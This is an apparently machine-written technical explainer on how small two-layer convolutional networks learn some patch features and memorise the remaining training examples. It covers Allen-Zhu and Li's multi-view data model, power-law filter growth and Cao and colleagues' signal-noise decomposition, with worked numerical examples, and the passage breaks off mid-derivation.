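# How a small convolutional network learns some patch features and memorises the remaining examples

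## What do learning a feature and memorising an example mean for a network that reads patches?

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images and similar inputs. It cuts an input into small pieces, called patches, and compares every patch with the same set of weight vectors, called filters, which it learns from labelled examples. The network can learn to label these examples correctly in two ways. In feature learning, the filters come to respond to something that members of a class share, such as the look of a wheel in pictures of cars, which also helps the network classify new pictures. In memorisation, they come to respond to accidental details of single pictures, which doesn't help with new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proved that one small network can do both in a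 single training run. It learns some of the features that mark the classes and memorises the examples it can't classify with those features.

### Training error and test error

In a classification task, each example pairs an input with one of k labels. The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. When a network has more adjustable weights than training examples, we can infer little about the test error from a training error of zero.

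Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the standard demonstration of memorisation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and between 86% and 89% on the test set, depending on the training options. They then replaced every training label with a random one and kept the training settings the same. The network again reached 100% on the training set, but only 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. It could also fit images made of random noise. When they corrupted only a share of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily with the share, so the network was apparently learning whatever regularity remained and memorising the rest.

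Networks can fit random labels with low training error. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, this would not happen if training only ever reached simple solutions, so we can't explain success on new examples that way. An explanation has to say which of the many zero-error solutions training reaches on a given kind of data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the architecture, the loss and the update rule are explicit, and that a researcher can record every weight at every step. But the process is complex, and real data in particular have defied simple description. The theorems on patches therefore use a small network and simplified data, so that someone can follow the training by hand.

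### The two-layer network

The input X consists of P patches x_1, …, x_P, each a list of d numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a colour image 64 pixels on a side. Cut into squares of 4 by 4 pixels, it yields 256 patches, and each patch holds 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 numbers because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. For each class i the network has m filters w_i,1, …, w_i,m, which are also lists of d numbers. The score of class i is

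F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p σ(⟨w_i,r , x_p⟩),

where r runs over the filters and p over the patches. The inner product ⟨w, x⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so it is large when the patch points in the same direction as the filter. The activation function σ then reshapes this response, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The filters form the first layer and the summation forms the second. Practical networks also train the weights of that summation. Here they stay fixed, so that everything the network learns sits in its filters.

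The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. It passes on weak positive responses in full proportion, and with many patches that becomes a problem. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data every patch may carry faint traces of any feature, with strength up to 1/k^1.5, and there are k² patches. For 100 classes that makes 10,000 traces of up to 0.001 each. Together they can contribute 10 to a score, while a real occurrence of the feature may contribute only 1. A linear classifier drowns in this. Their remedy is a smoothed ReLU with a power q and a threshold ϱ:

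- σ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0,
- σ(z) = z^q / (q ϱ^(q−1)) for z between 0 and ϱ,
- σ(z) = z − (1 − 1/q) ϱ for z above ϱ.

With q = 4, as they use in the main text, and ϱ = 0.5 for illustration, a response of 1 becomes 0.625. A response of 0.001 becomes 2 × 10⁻¹², and ten thousand of those add up to 2 × 10⁻⁸. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the simpler form σ(z) = max(0, z)^q with q greater than 2, which suppresses weak responses in the same way. The power also affects training, because the slope of σ grows with the response. For q = 3, the slope at a response of 0.2 is four times the slope at 0.1.

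Training uses the cross-entropy loss to measure how wrong the scores are. The scores are converted into probabilities, with class i given the probability e^F_i / Σ_j e^F_j, and the loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability of its true class. With two classes labelled +1 and −1 and a single score f, the loss on an example with label y is log(1 + e^(−y f)). The filters start as random Gaussian vectors whose entries have standard deviation σ_0. Each step of gradient descent then computes how the average loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

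The gradient of σ(⟨w, x⟩) with respect to the filter w is the slope σ′(⟨w, x⟩) times the patch x, so each step adds multiples of training patches to the filter. A trained filter is therefore its random start plus a mixture of patches, and Cao and colleagues base their signal-noise decomposition on this fact. For the filters of its true class, an example's contribution to the step is proportional to one minus the probability that the network already gives that class, so an example at 99% contributes a fiftieth as much as one at 50%. Once the network classifies an example confidently, by whatever means, that example has almost no further influence.

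### A worked example with two patches

Cao and colleagues reduce the input to two patches. One holds the signal vector μ multiplied by the label y, which is +1 or −1. The other holds a random noise vector ξ that is independent of the label and perpendicular to μ. The network has filters for +1 and filters for −1. Its score f is the output of the +1 filters minus the output of the −1 filters, so the network predicts +1 when f is positive.

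Let d = 4, μ = (2, 0, 0, 0) and σ(z) = max(0, z)³, and let two networks each have one filter per class. The signal network has the filters (1, 0, 0, 0) for +1 and (−1, 0, 0, 0) for −1. The noise network's filters are the noise patch of training example A for +1 and the noise patch of training example B for −1.

| Example | Label | Signal patch | Noise patch | Score, signal network | Score, noise network |
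|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | +1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 0) | +8 | +125 |
| B (training) | −1 | (−2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, −1, 0) | −8 | −125 |
| C (new) | +1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1, 2) | +8 | −27 |

Both networks have zero training error, and the noise network has larger margins and therefore lower loss. The signal network works on C as it did on the training examples. In the noise network, the filter for +1 has inner product 1 − 2 = −1 with C's noise, which σ maps to 0, and the filter for −1 has inner product 2 + 1 = 3, which σ maps to 27, so the network wrongly predicts −1. If C's noise had pointed the opposite way, the score would have been +1 and the prediction right, but the direction of the noise is unrelated to the label. Over many new examples, with the two labels equally common, the noise network is right half the time.

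In realistic dimensions the failure looks less dramatic, because two independent noise vectors are nearly at right angles when d is large. Their inner product is typically about 1/√d of their squared length, or 1% for d = 10,000, and cubing reduces that to a millionth. A filter tuned to one example's noise therefore gives almost no output on any other example, so the network can memorise one example with little effect on the rest.

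A feature is a direction in patch space that marks a class, and the network has learned it when at least one filter of that class has a large inner product with it. Allen-Zhu and Li's data model gives each class two such directions, while Cao and colleagues' model gives each class one. The network has memorised an example when it fits that example through a large inner product between a filter and the example's own noise. It does not store a copy of the picture, and a single filter can contain components of both a feature and an example's noise. The sharp division between signal and noise is an assumption of these data models, and photographs have no such given division.

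### Why a fixed set of features was not enough

Much of the early theory of networks with more weights than examples left no room for features in this sense. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected networks as the width of their layers grows without limit. Write W for all the weights, W_0 for their starting values and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A sufficiently wide network then behaves like its linear approximation around the start,

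f(W, x) ≈ f(W_0, x) + ⟨W − W_0, ∇f(W_0, x)⟩.

The gradients at the start of training act as fixed features, and training only chooses how to combine them. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at the other, and in the limit it stays constant during training. The problem becomes linear, and mathematicians understand linear problems well. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) says this regime explains why extra weights help optimisation and how a model can reach zero training error and still do well on new data, but that linearised networks are significantly less powerful than fully trained ones.

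Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) measured the difference in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They called the regime "lazy" because the weights hardly move, and showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor. On CIFAR-10, a widened version of the standard VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when linearised. A wide ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of that gap arises because the linearised networks failed to fit the training set, classifying only 61.0% and 55.0% of it correctly. A specially designed linearised network in other work had reached 77.4% test accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li also found a gap using different models. Their best NTK model scored 76.66% on CIFAR-10, while their weakest ordinary ResNet averaged 93.65%.

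In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) examined AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models trained on the large ImageNet collection and found that the filters had moved far from their starting values. The trained filters amplified the pixels within a patch that most change the network's output. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features can also be defined meaningfully in the lazy regime, as statistical correlations between data points that evolve during training. That is a different sense of "feature" from the one used here, which requires a filter to turn from its random start towards a pattern such as a wheel.

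The linear theory also has a defect when used to explain which features a network learns. Kernel training with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the random start cannot affect the outcome. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted a theory in which the random start could affect the outcome, so they continued a two-year-old line of work on simplified patches. They called the NTK picture "feature selection", as opposed to feature learning.

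### Patch models before 2020

Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, cut a string of +1s and −1s into pairs. An input is positive if it contains the pair (1, 1) or the pair (−1, −1), and negative otherwise. Their convolutional network keeps only each filter's strongest response across the pairs. They trained a small version with four filters and a large one with 200 on the same twelve examples, in which every positive input contained both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both versions reached zero training error. The large one learned the exact rule, but the small one learned only some of the patterns and so failed on inputs that contained only the others. They proved that this happens to the small network with probability of roughly two thirds, and that networks with at least 240 filters almost always learn the rule. A network can therefore miss a feature because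 it can fit the training set without it. Neither network memorises examples here, because with only four possible pairs there is no noise particular to an example to fit.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Nonlinear Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Zhang and Zhu, 2019) studies a model closer to the later ones. Each input contains one key pattern that sets its label, such as the wheel of a vehicle, among patches of random directions. The paper proves that some filters turn towards the key pattern and grow much faster than the others, until they dominate the output. In an experiment, each image was built from nine small handwritten digits, with a "1" somewhere in every positive image and a "6" in every negative one. Most of the 200 trained filters came to look like a "1" or a "6". But the loss was −y f, which never levels off, so classifying an example correctly does not reduce its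 influence on the we
updates. The analysis therefore cannot show training stopping short because the easy examples no longer have much influence.

That effect is central to *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019). Its inputs have two components. One carries a pattern that a linear rule can separate, but with so much noise that learning it takes many examples. The other carries one of three nearly identical directions, which no linear rule can separate but which a network can learn from few examples. In the paper's main illustration, 60% of the examples contain both components and 20% contain each one alone. With small training steps, the network fits the three directions first. The 60% then contribute little to further training, so the network has to learn the noisy pattern from the 20% that contain nothing else. With large steps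 at the start, it learns the noisy pattern from all 80% of the examples that carry it and fits the three directions after the step size drops. Li, Wei and Ma reproduced the effect by adding a small artificial patch to CIFAR-10 images. The network trained with small steps relied on the patch early and did worse on unmodified images.

Li and colleagues call the three directions "memorizable", but they recur across examples and carry over to new ones, so they are a feature in the terms defined above. The 2020 paper, which Yuanzhi Li also co-wrote, explains how the two papers differ. In the 2019 data, the two patterns are unlike each other, and the size of the training steps determines which one the network learns first. In the 2020 data, the features of a class are interchangeable, and the random starting weights determine which ones the network learns.

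## Why does gradient descent learn only one of a class's two features?

A photograph of a car usually shows both wheels and headlights, and either would be enough to identify the car. A photograph taken from the front may hide the wheels. Allen-Zhu and Li model this in a thought experiment with two classes and four features, where v_1 and v_2 mark class 1, and v_3 and v_4 mark class 2. In 80% of each class's examples, both of its features appear with weight 1. Another 10% contain only the class's first feature, and the last 10% contain only its second. Every example also contains one feature of the other class with weight 0.1, just as a car's headlights can look a little like a cat's eyes.

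A network trained on these examples by gradient descent quickly learns one feature of each class, say v_1 and v_3. It can then classify the 80% of training examples that show both features of their class and the 10% that show only the learned one. It fits the remaining 10% by memorising their noise and never learns v_2 or v_4.

The network has room for all four features. Two filters per class, one for each feature, would classify every example correctly, and the networks in the theorem have many more than two. Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning*, a 2021 plain-language account of the work, says that the network runs out of training examples that still produce a gradient, not out of capacity. This explains why v_2 stays unlearned once v_1 is well ahead, but not why v_1 gets ahead when the two features are equally common and equally strong. The random starting weights give v_1 its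 lead, and the curved part of the activation function enlarges it.

### The full data model

The full model has k classes, and each class i has two features, v_i,1 and v_i,2. All 2k feature vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. An example consists of P = k² patches. Its class is random, with equal chances for all k, and both features of that class occupy a few patches each. Every feature of every other class also has a small chance, s/k, of occupying a few patches, where s is at most k^0.2. A patch that carries the feature v has the form

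x_p = z_p v + Σ α_p,v′ v′ + ξ_p.

Here z_p is the strength of the feature on that patch. The sum adds a small multiple of each of the 2k features, with coefficients α between 0 and γ = 1/k^1.5. Allen-Zhu and Li call this sum feature noise. The last term, ξ_p, is Gaussian noise whose length is small compared with that of a feature. Patches that carry no feature contain only feature noise and Gaussian noise.

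Multi-view and single-view examples differ in the total weight of each feature, summed over the patches that carry it:

| Part of the example | Multi-view example | Single-view example |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of its class | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| The other feature of its class | at least 1 | about ρ, which is small |
| A feature of another class, where one occurs | up to 0.4 | up to Γ, which is smaller still |
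| Traces of any feature, on every patch | up to 1/k^1.5 each | up to 1/k^1.5 each |

The thought experiment simplifies this in two ways. Its single-view examples lack one feature completely, whereas here the feature is still present with weight ρ. In the proof's example parameters, ρ is 1/k^0.2 up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, ρ is 0.40 for 100 classes and 0.25 for 1,000, so the "missing" feature is faint only when there are very many classes. The theorem holds for "sufficiently large" k, with no threshold given. Single-view examples are also far more common in the thought experiment, where they make up 20% of the data, while in the theorem their share π shrinks like one over a power of k.

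The model places few other restrictions on the data. The features can appear on any patches, with their weight spread over those patches in any way, and the traces can depend on anything else in the example. One feature of a class can even be consistently stronger than the other. For instance, if wheels always have more weight than headlights, the proof still shows that the network has some chance of learning headlights instead of wheels.

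### Why a linear rule fails on these data

A linear rule would score class i by adding up the inner products of v_i,1 and v_i,2 with all the patches. The traces overwhelm this rule, as the earlier example with 100 classes showed. More classes make the problem worse, because the traces of each wrong-class feature can total as much as γP = √k. We can't count on the traces to cancel, because they are never negative and, in this model, can depend on the rest of the example.

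Raising each response to a power before adding would remove the traces, but a feature spread over several patches could then score lower than a weaker feature on a single patch. Suppose the right class has a feature of total weight 1 spread evenly over four patches, and a wrong class has a feature of weight 0.4 on one patch. With fourth powers, the right class scores 4 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.016 and the wrong class scores 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026, so the rule picks the wrong class. Longer filters don't help, because they multiply both scores by the same factor.

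The smoothed ReLU avoids both problems because it flattens only the weak responses. With q = 4, a threshold of 0.5 and filters of length 10, the right class in this example scores 8.5 and the wrong class scores 3.6. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that no polynomial of fixed degree can do this, citing the Markov brothers' inequality, which limits how sharply such a polynomial can bend. They also conjecture that kernel methods can't learn these data efficiently. If they are right, the neural tangent kernel would also fail here, and a network would need to learn its features.

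### How a small lead becomes a large one

The flat part of the activation function suppresses the traces, but it also slows learning for any filter that responds weakly. Suppose the class "car" has two features, wheels and headlights. Let a be the alignment (inner product) between a car filter and the wheel direction, and let b be the alignment between a car filter and the headlight direction. The two alignments may come from the same filter or from different ones. Wheels and headlights are perpendicular directions on separate patches, so at this stage a and b grow independently.

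Consider a car example whose wheel patch has weight z. The filter's response to that patch is about az. Gradient descent adds the patch to the filter, multiplied by the slope of the activation function at az and by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network currently gives to the class "car". The patch has a component z in the wheel direction, and below the threshold ϱ the slope is (az/ϱ)^(q−1). The example therefore raises a in proportion to

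(1 − p) · (az/ϱ)^(q−1) · z = (1 − p) · z^q · (a/ϱ)^(q−1).

At the start of training, the network gives every class a probability of about 1/k, so 1 − p is close to 1 for every car example. The weights z are fixed by the data, so a grows at a rate proportional to a^(q−1). Examples of other classes lower a when they contain something like a wheel, but this effect is negligible. About s/k of them contain one, and each has a weight of p ≈ 1/k, so their total effect is about s/k², compared with about 1/k from the car examples.

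For q = 4 and a suitable unit of time, the growth law is da/dt = a³. Its solution is

a(t) = a_0 / √(1 − 2a_0² t),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(2a_0²). Suppose the wheel alignment starts at 0.10 and the headlight alignment at 0.09. The wheel alignment then blows up at t = 50. At that moment the headlight alignment is still only about 0.21, and its own blow-up would come at t = 61.7.

| Time | Wheel alignment a | Headlight alignment b | Ratio a/b |
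|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 1.11 |
| 25 | 0.141 | 0.117 | 1.21 |
| 40 | 0.224 | 0.152 | 1.47 |
| 45 | 0.316 | 0.173 | 1.83 |
| 49 | 0.707 | 0.198 | 3.57 |
| 49.5 | 1.000 | 0.202 | 4.95 |

The two alignments separate mostly at the very end. For the first 40 units of time they look much alike, and if training stopped there, the network would have no clear preference between the features. In the actual network the blow-up never completes, because the activation function becomes linear above ϱ and its slope stops rising.

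The power q determines how much the wheel alignment's relative lead grows. If q were 2, both alignments would grow exponentially at the same rate, so their ratio would stay at 1.11 and the headlight alignment would be 0.90 when the wheel alignment reached 1. For q = 3 it would be 0.47, and for q = 4 it is 0.20. The proof therefore requires q to be at least 3.

The size of the starting weights matters too. Under da/dt = a³, the difference 1/b² − 1/a² stays constant, so when a blows up, b has reached

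b_0 / √(1 − (b_0/a_0)²).

The headlight alignment ends at a fixed multiple of its starting value b_0, about 2.3 when the wheel alignment leads by 0.10 to 0.09. If both starts are ten times smaller, the headlight alignment also ends ten times smaller, at about 0.02, while the wheel alignment still blows up. With small starting weights, the network therefore learns almost only one feature, but it takes longer, with the blow-up moving from t = 50 to t = 5,000. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives a matching law for two-layer networks in general. Multiplying the starting weights by α multiplies the speed at which each filter turns towards its direction by α^(κ−2), where κ is the power with which the quantity driving the filter scales with its weights. Here κ is q, and α = 0.1 gives the 100-fold slowdown.

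Allen-Zhu and Li prove a step-by-step version of this comparison and liken it to the tensor power method, which extracts the components of a multi-dimensional array through the same kind of accelerating growth. Their proof requires the starting lead to exceed a margin of one over a power of log k. When the leading alignment reaches a constant size, the other is then at most a power of log k times its starting size. With many classes, the network has therefore learned wheels while its headlight alignment is still about as small as it was at random initialization.

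Extending the result to a whole network requires a much longer proof, because the other filters, classes and patches could disturb the growth law. The proof uses induction over training steps to show that a car filter stays nearly perpendicular to the features of all other classes, that its response to a wheel patch stays close to az, and that its response to the noise of multi-view examples stays tiny. Each bound at one step helps to establish all three at the next.

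### Why the second feature doesn't catch up

The factor 1 − p stops the network from learning the second feature. Nearly all car examples show both wheels and headlights, so once the network identifies them by their wheels, p approaches 1, and 1 − p shrinks for the headlight patches as much as for the wheel patches. With the head start alone, the headlight alignment in the example above would still take off at t = 61.7, less than 12 units after the wheel alignment.

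Since the growth rates of both alignments contain the same factor, 1 − p, we can absorb it by measuring time on a clock that advances by 1 − p per unit of training time. This clock slows down as the network becomes confident and eventually almost stops. The table above still holds in clock time. For the later stages, we set ϱ = 1, assume two classes and ignore the small score of the other class. The wheel alignment reaches 1 at clock time 49.5. From then on, the activation function is linear for wheels, so the wheel alignment rises by 1 per unit of clock time. The headlight alignment would not reach 1 until clock time 61.2, which is 11.7 units later. By then the wheel alignment is 12.7 and the score is 12, so 1 − p is about six millionths. Reaching that point takes about 160,000 units of training time, whereas the wheel alignment reached 1 after about 100.

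So with starts of 0.10 and 0.09, a long enough run would still learn the second feature, but extremely late. With starts of 0.010 and 0.009, the clock would have to advance by 1,173 units instead of 11.7. The waiting time grows exponentially with that number, so no training run could last long enough. The random starting weights must therefore be small for the second feature to stay unlearned, and in the proof they shrink as the number of classes grows.

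The proof makes the same argument by bounding how far the headlight alignment can move after every class has learned a feature. From then on, each step raises the sum of the leading alignments over all k classes by at least a constant times η(1 − p), where η is the step size and 1 − p is averaged over the multi-view examples. But no alignment can exceed a power of log k, because 1 − p is negligible by then. The sum of 1 − p over all remaining steps is therefore at most about k/η, ignoring logarithmic factors. A headlight alignment of size σ_0 moves by about ησ_0^(q−1)(1 − p) per step, so it can move by at most about kσ_0^(q−1) in the rest of training. Allen-Zhu and Li choose the starting weights so that σ_0^(q−2) = 1/k, which makes this bound equal to σ_0, the alignment's starting size. For q = 4, this gives σ_0 = 1/√k, or 0.1 for 100 classes.

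Cars that show only headlights are an exception to the argument, because a network that has learned only wheels can't classify them and their factor 1 − p stays large. In the thought experiment they are one ninth of the class-1 examples that contain v_2. They would keep pulling the network towards v_2 at a ninth of the earlier strength if it didn't fit them through their noise instead. In the full model they are so rare that their total effect on the headlight alignment also stays within about σ_0. The proof therefore depends on single-view examples being rare. With enough headlight-only cars in the training set, we should expect the network to learn headlights too.

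*Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar theorem for a slightly simplified version of the same data. It shows that ordinary training can leave the network with only one feature for almost all classes, though its main aim is to compare ordinary training with a method that blends pairs of examples. The paper also calculates how the gradient shrinks in a linear model, where each example is a mixture βv_1 + (1 − β)v_2 with β between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the alignment with v_1 exceeds the alignment with v_2 by C log k. Every example contains at least 0.1 of v_1, so its score for the correct class is at least 0.1 C log k, and each of the k wrong classes has a probability of at most about k^(−0.1C). The gradient towards v_2 is then at most of order k^(1−0.1C), which becomes small once C is well above 10.

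Yet Chidambaram and colleagues note that such a large gap doesn't naturally arise when a linear model trains on these data. In a linear model, the gradient increases an alignment by (1 − p) times the weight of the feature, whatever the alignment's current size. If one feature's alignment starts slightly smaller than the other's, it stays only slightly smaller as both become large. The vanishing gradient can keep the second feature's alignment small only if something else has already separated the two, and in the patch network power-law growth causes that separation.

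Unequal features can have a similar effect even without power-law growth. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the features are fixed and differ in strength. It defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. It proves that, under the cross-entropy loss, the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker one. In its main illustration, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units separates two classes of points in the plane. When a slight shift of the points allows a straight line to separate the classes, the network relies on the horizontal coordinate and ignores the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't change this.

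In that analysis, which feature the network misses depends only on the data, not the random start. When all features are equally strong, the equations separate, and learning one feature doesn't slow the learning of another. In the patch model, the network still learns two equally strong features to very different degrees, and a new random start can reverse which one it learns better. Only the patch model therefore predicts that several networks trained on the same data will miss different features.

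### Which feature the network learns

Allen-Zhu and Li can predict before training begins which feature the network will learn. For class i and feature ℓ (1 or 2), Λ_i,ℓ is the largest initial alignment with the feature among the class's m filters. The feature's strength, S_i,ℓ, is the sum of z^q over the patches that carry the feature, averaged over all multi-view training examples, with examples outside class i counted as zero. An alignment a that starts at a_0 grows as da/dt = S a^(q−1), so it blows up in a time proportional to 1/(S a_0^(q−2)). The network therefore first learns the feature with the larger S^(1/(q−2)) · Λ.

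The "lottery winning" set, written M, contains the class-feature pairs that are clearly ahead by this measure. With ℓ′ standing for the other feature of the class, the pair (i, ℓ) belongs to M if

Λ_i,ℓ ≥ Λ_i,ℓ′ · (S_i,ℓ′ / S_i,ℓ)^(1/(q−2)) · (1 + 1/log² m).

If (i, ℓ) is in M, the network learns v_i,ℓ, and its alignment with v_i,ℓ′ stays at about σ_0 until the end of training.

Suppose wheels always appear on one patch with weight 1.2 and headlights on one patch with weight 1. For q = 4, the ratio of strengths is 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07, and its square root is 1.44. The network learns headlights instead of wheels only if its best headlight filter happens to start with an alignment more than 44% higher than its best wheel filter's.

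If the two features are equally strong, each has the same chance of being in M, by symmetry. If they aren't, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weaker one's chance is still at least one over a power of the width m. In the wheel and headlight example, this lower bound falls roughly as m^(−1.07), so doubling the number of filters about halves it. The bound falls because the largest of many random numbers varies little from one draw to the next. With a handful of filters, the best starting alignments for wheels and headlights can easily differ by 44%. With thousands, both are close to their expected value, so the features' strengths in the data nearly always determine which one is in M. Widening the network therefore makes the outcome more predictable only when the features are unequal. The paper's theorem on averaging several networks relies on the weaker feature's remaining chance.

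M contains at most one feature of each class, and neither if the two are nearly tied. When the two features have equal strength, the probability of a near-tie is at most of order 1/log m, which goes to zero slowly as the width m grows. At 1,000 filters, 1/log m is still 0.14. In the limit, M contains one feature for nearly every class, so the network learns about k of the 2k features. The theorem makes no prediction for near-ties, where the network may learn both features.

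### Which filters take part

The same growth law applies to the filters within a class. All the car filters respond to the same wheel patches and have the same factor 1 − p, so they differ only in their starting alignments. Among 100 random filters, the largest alignment with the wheel direction averages about 2.5σ_0, while a typical one lies within σ_0 of zero. By the formula above, a filter that starts at σ_0 has grown by only 9% when the best filter starts growing rapidly. The car examples then stop contributing gradient, so the weaker filter stays roughly the same. About half of the filters start with a negative alignment. They respond negatively to wheel patches, where the activation function has slope zero, so wheels don't change them.

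Allen-Zhu and Li define the contenders of a class as the filters whose starting alignment with one of its two features is within a factor of about 1 − 1/log k of the best. They prove that there are at most of order log⁵ k contenders and that every other filter keeps an alignment of about σ_0 with both features. Because the activation function flattens weak responses, all these other filters together add almost nothing to the score. The bound on the number of contenders is only informative when k, the number of classes, is enormous. For k = 100, log⁵ k is already about 2,000, more than the 100 filters per class that the main theorem allows. The qualitative result depends less on k, since it follows from how rarely a random filter comes close to the best one.

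In this account, extra filters raise the best starting alignment, which shortens the slow first phase, and make it likely that each feature has at least one filter with a positive alignment. But they don't lead the network to learn more features. A filter that starts out best aligned with headlights still grows too slowly if another filter has a large enough lead on wheels. The two filters never compete for the same patch, and the wheel filter slows the headlight filter only by driving the probability p towards 1.

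A recent experiment supports the claim that starting weights determine how the work is divided among filters. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) trains both layers of a network on 2,000 Gaussian inputs with labels from a fixed "teacher" network. Its theory uses only the starting weights to predict each hidden unit's share of the output once the network fits the data. In 20 runs at each width, the units always turned towards the teacher's directions before the network fitted the labels. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted and observed shares had a correlation of at least 0.948 at every width. The inputs have no patches or pairs of interchangeable features, so the experiment is evidence about which filters grow, but not about whether a network learns wheels or headlights.

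## What decides whether a network learns the signal or memorises the noise?

In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the noise is weak compared with the features, and the network memorises only the few examples that it can't classify with the features it has learned. With stronger noise or fewer examples, gradient descent can memorise the whole training set and learn no features. Cao and colleagues studied a model in which one patch holds the signal vector and the other holds noise, and found that the outcome depends on the product n·SNR^q. Here n is the number of training examples, q is the power in the activation function, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The network learns the signal and does well on new examples if this product is large, but memorises the noise and does badly on them if it is small.

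### What the two-patch model leaves out

As in the first section's worked example, one patch is yμ, where y is the label, and the other is a noise vector ξ. The two labels are equally likely. The noise is Gaussian, and its variance is σ_p² in every direction perpendicular to μ and zero along μ. When the dimension d is high, the length of ξ is close to σ_p√d, so SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d).

For example, with d = 10,000 and σ_p = 0.05, a noise patch has a length of about 5, and a signal of length 1 gives an SNR of 0.2. But the noise spreads over 10,000 directions and contributes only about 0.05 in each, so anyone who knew μ could classify every example correctly.

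The output for class j, which is +1 or −1, is an average over the m filters of that class:

F_j = (1/m) Σ_r [σ(⟨w_j,r , yμ⟩) + σ(⟨w_j,r , ξ⟩)],

where σ(z) = max(0, z)^q as before. Compared with the multi-view model, very little of the data's structure remains:

| | Multi-view model | Two-patch model |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | k | 2 |
| Features | two per class | one vector μ, whose sign gives the class |
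| Patches per example | k² | 2 |
| Strength of the features | varies, and one is faint in single-view examples | the same in every example |
| Traces of other features | on every patch | none |
| Length of the noise | small compared with a feature | any |
| Activation function | a power, then linear | a power throughout |

The model has only one feature and no single-view examples, so it can't explain why a network learns wheels and misses headlights. The classification task also doesn't require a nonlinear network. A linear rule that takes the inner product of μ with each patch and adds the results gets exactly y‖μ‖², because the noise is perpendicular to μ. The only difficulty is that, when d is larger than n, many other rules also fit the training set, and gradient descent may find one of those.

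The noise can have any length, and a filter can change only along the signal vector μ and the n training noise vectors. This makes it possible to track all of training with n + 1 numbers per filter, and to prove when the network succeeds and when it fails.

### Splitting a filter into signal and noise

Since each training step only adds multiples of training patches to a filter, a filter of class j always has the form

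w = w(0) + j γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_i ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²,

where w(0) is its random start and ξ_i is the noise patch of training example i. This is the signal-noise decomposition. The coefficient γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρ_i measures how far it has memorised example i. All of them start at zero.

In the worked example from the first section, μ = (2, 0, 0, 0) and the noise patch ξ_A is (0, 1, 2, 0), so their squared lengths are 4 and 5. If a +1 filter starts at zero and ends at (1, 1, 2, 0), it equals 2μ/4 + 5ξ_A/5, which means γ = 2 and ρ_A = 5. The formula divides by the squared lengths so that these coefficients match the filter's inner products with μ and ξ_A. In general, the match is exact for the signal, apart from the random start, but only approximate for the noise, because the noise vectors of different examples are only nearly perpendicular.

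Write p_i for the probability that the network currently gives to the true label of example i, and η for the step size. One step then changes the coefficients as follows:

- γ increases by (η/nm) · ‖μ‖² · Σ_i (1 − p_i) σ′(⟨w, y_i μ⟩).
- ρ_i increases by (η/nm) · ‖ξ_i‖² · (1 − p_i) σ′(⟨w, ξ_i⟩) if example i belongs to the filter's class, and decreases by the same amount if it doesn't.

Most of the factors are the same in both lines. The 1/n appears because the loss averages over the examples, and the 1/m because the output averages over the filters. The squared length appears because adding a patch to a filter raises their inner product by the patch's squared length. The factor 1 − p_i and the slope σ′ have the same effects as in the growth of the wheel and headlight alignments.

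The lines differ in the sum because the signal vector occurs in all n examples, so all of them contribute to learning it, while the noise vector ξ_i occurs only in example i. Only about half of the examples act on a given filter, though. A +1 filter that already points along μ responds only to the signal patches of the +1 examples. If it starts out pointing the other way, it responds to the −1 examples. Training then reduces that response towards zero, where the slope vanishes, so the filter stops supporting the wrong class but doesn't learn the signal.

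Cao and colleagues prefer these coefficients to the inner products tracked in earlier proofs, because each coefficient moves in only one direction. γ never falls, and ρ_i never falls for filters of the example's own class. The inner product of a filter with ξ_i can both rise and fall, because the noise in each of the other examples changes it slightly.

### How fast each part grows

Let a be the largest inner product of any +1 filter with μ, and let b be the largest inner product of any +1 filter with the noise of one particular +1 example. At the start the network gives both labels a probability of about 1/2, and half of the n examples act on a. Since σ′(z) = q z^(q−1) for positive z, each step raises

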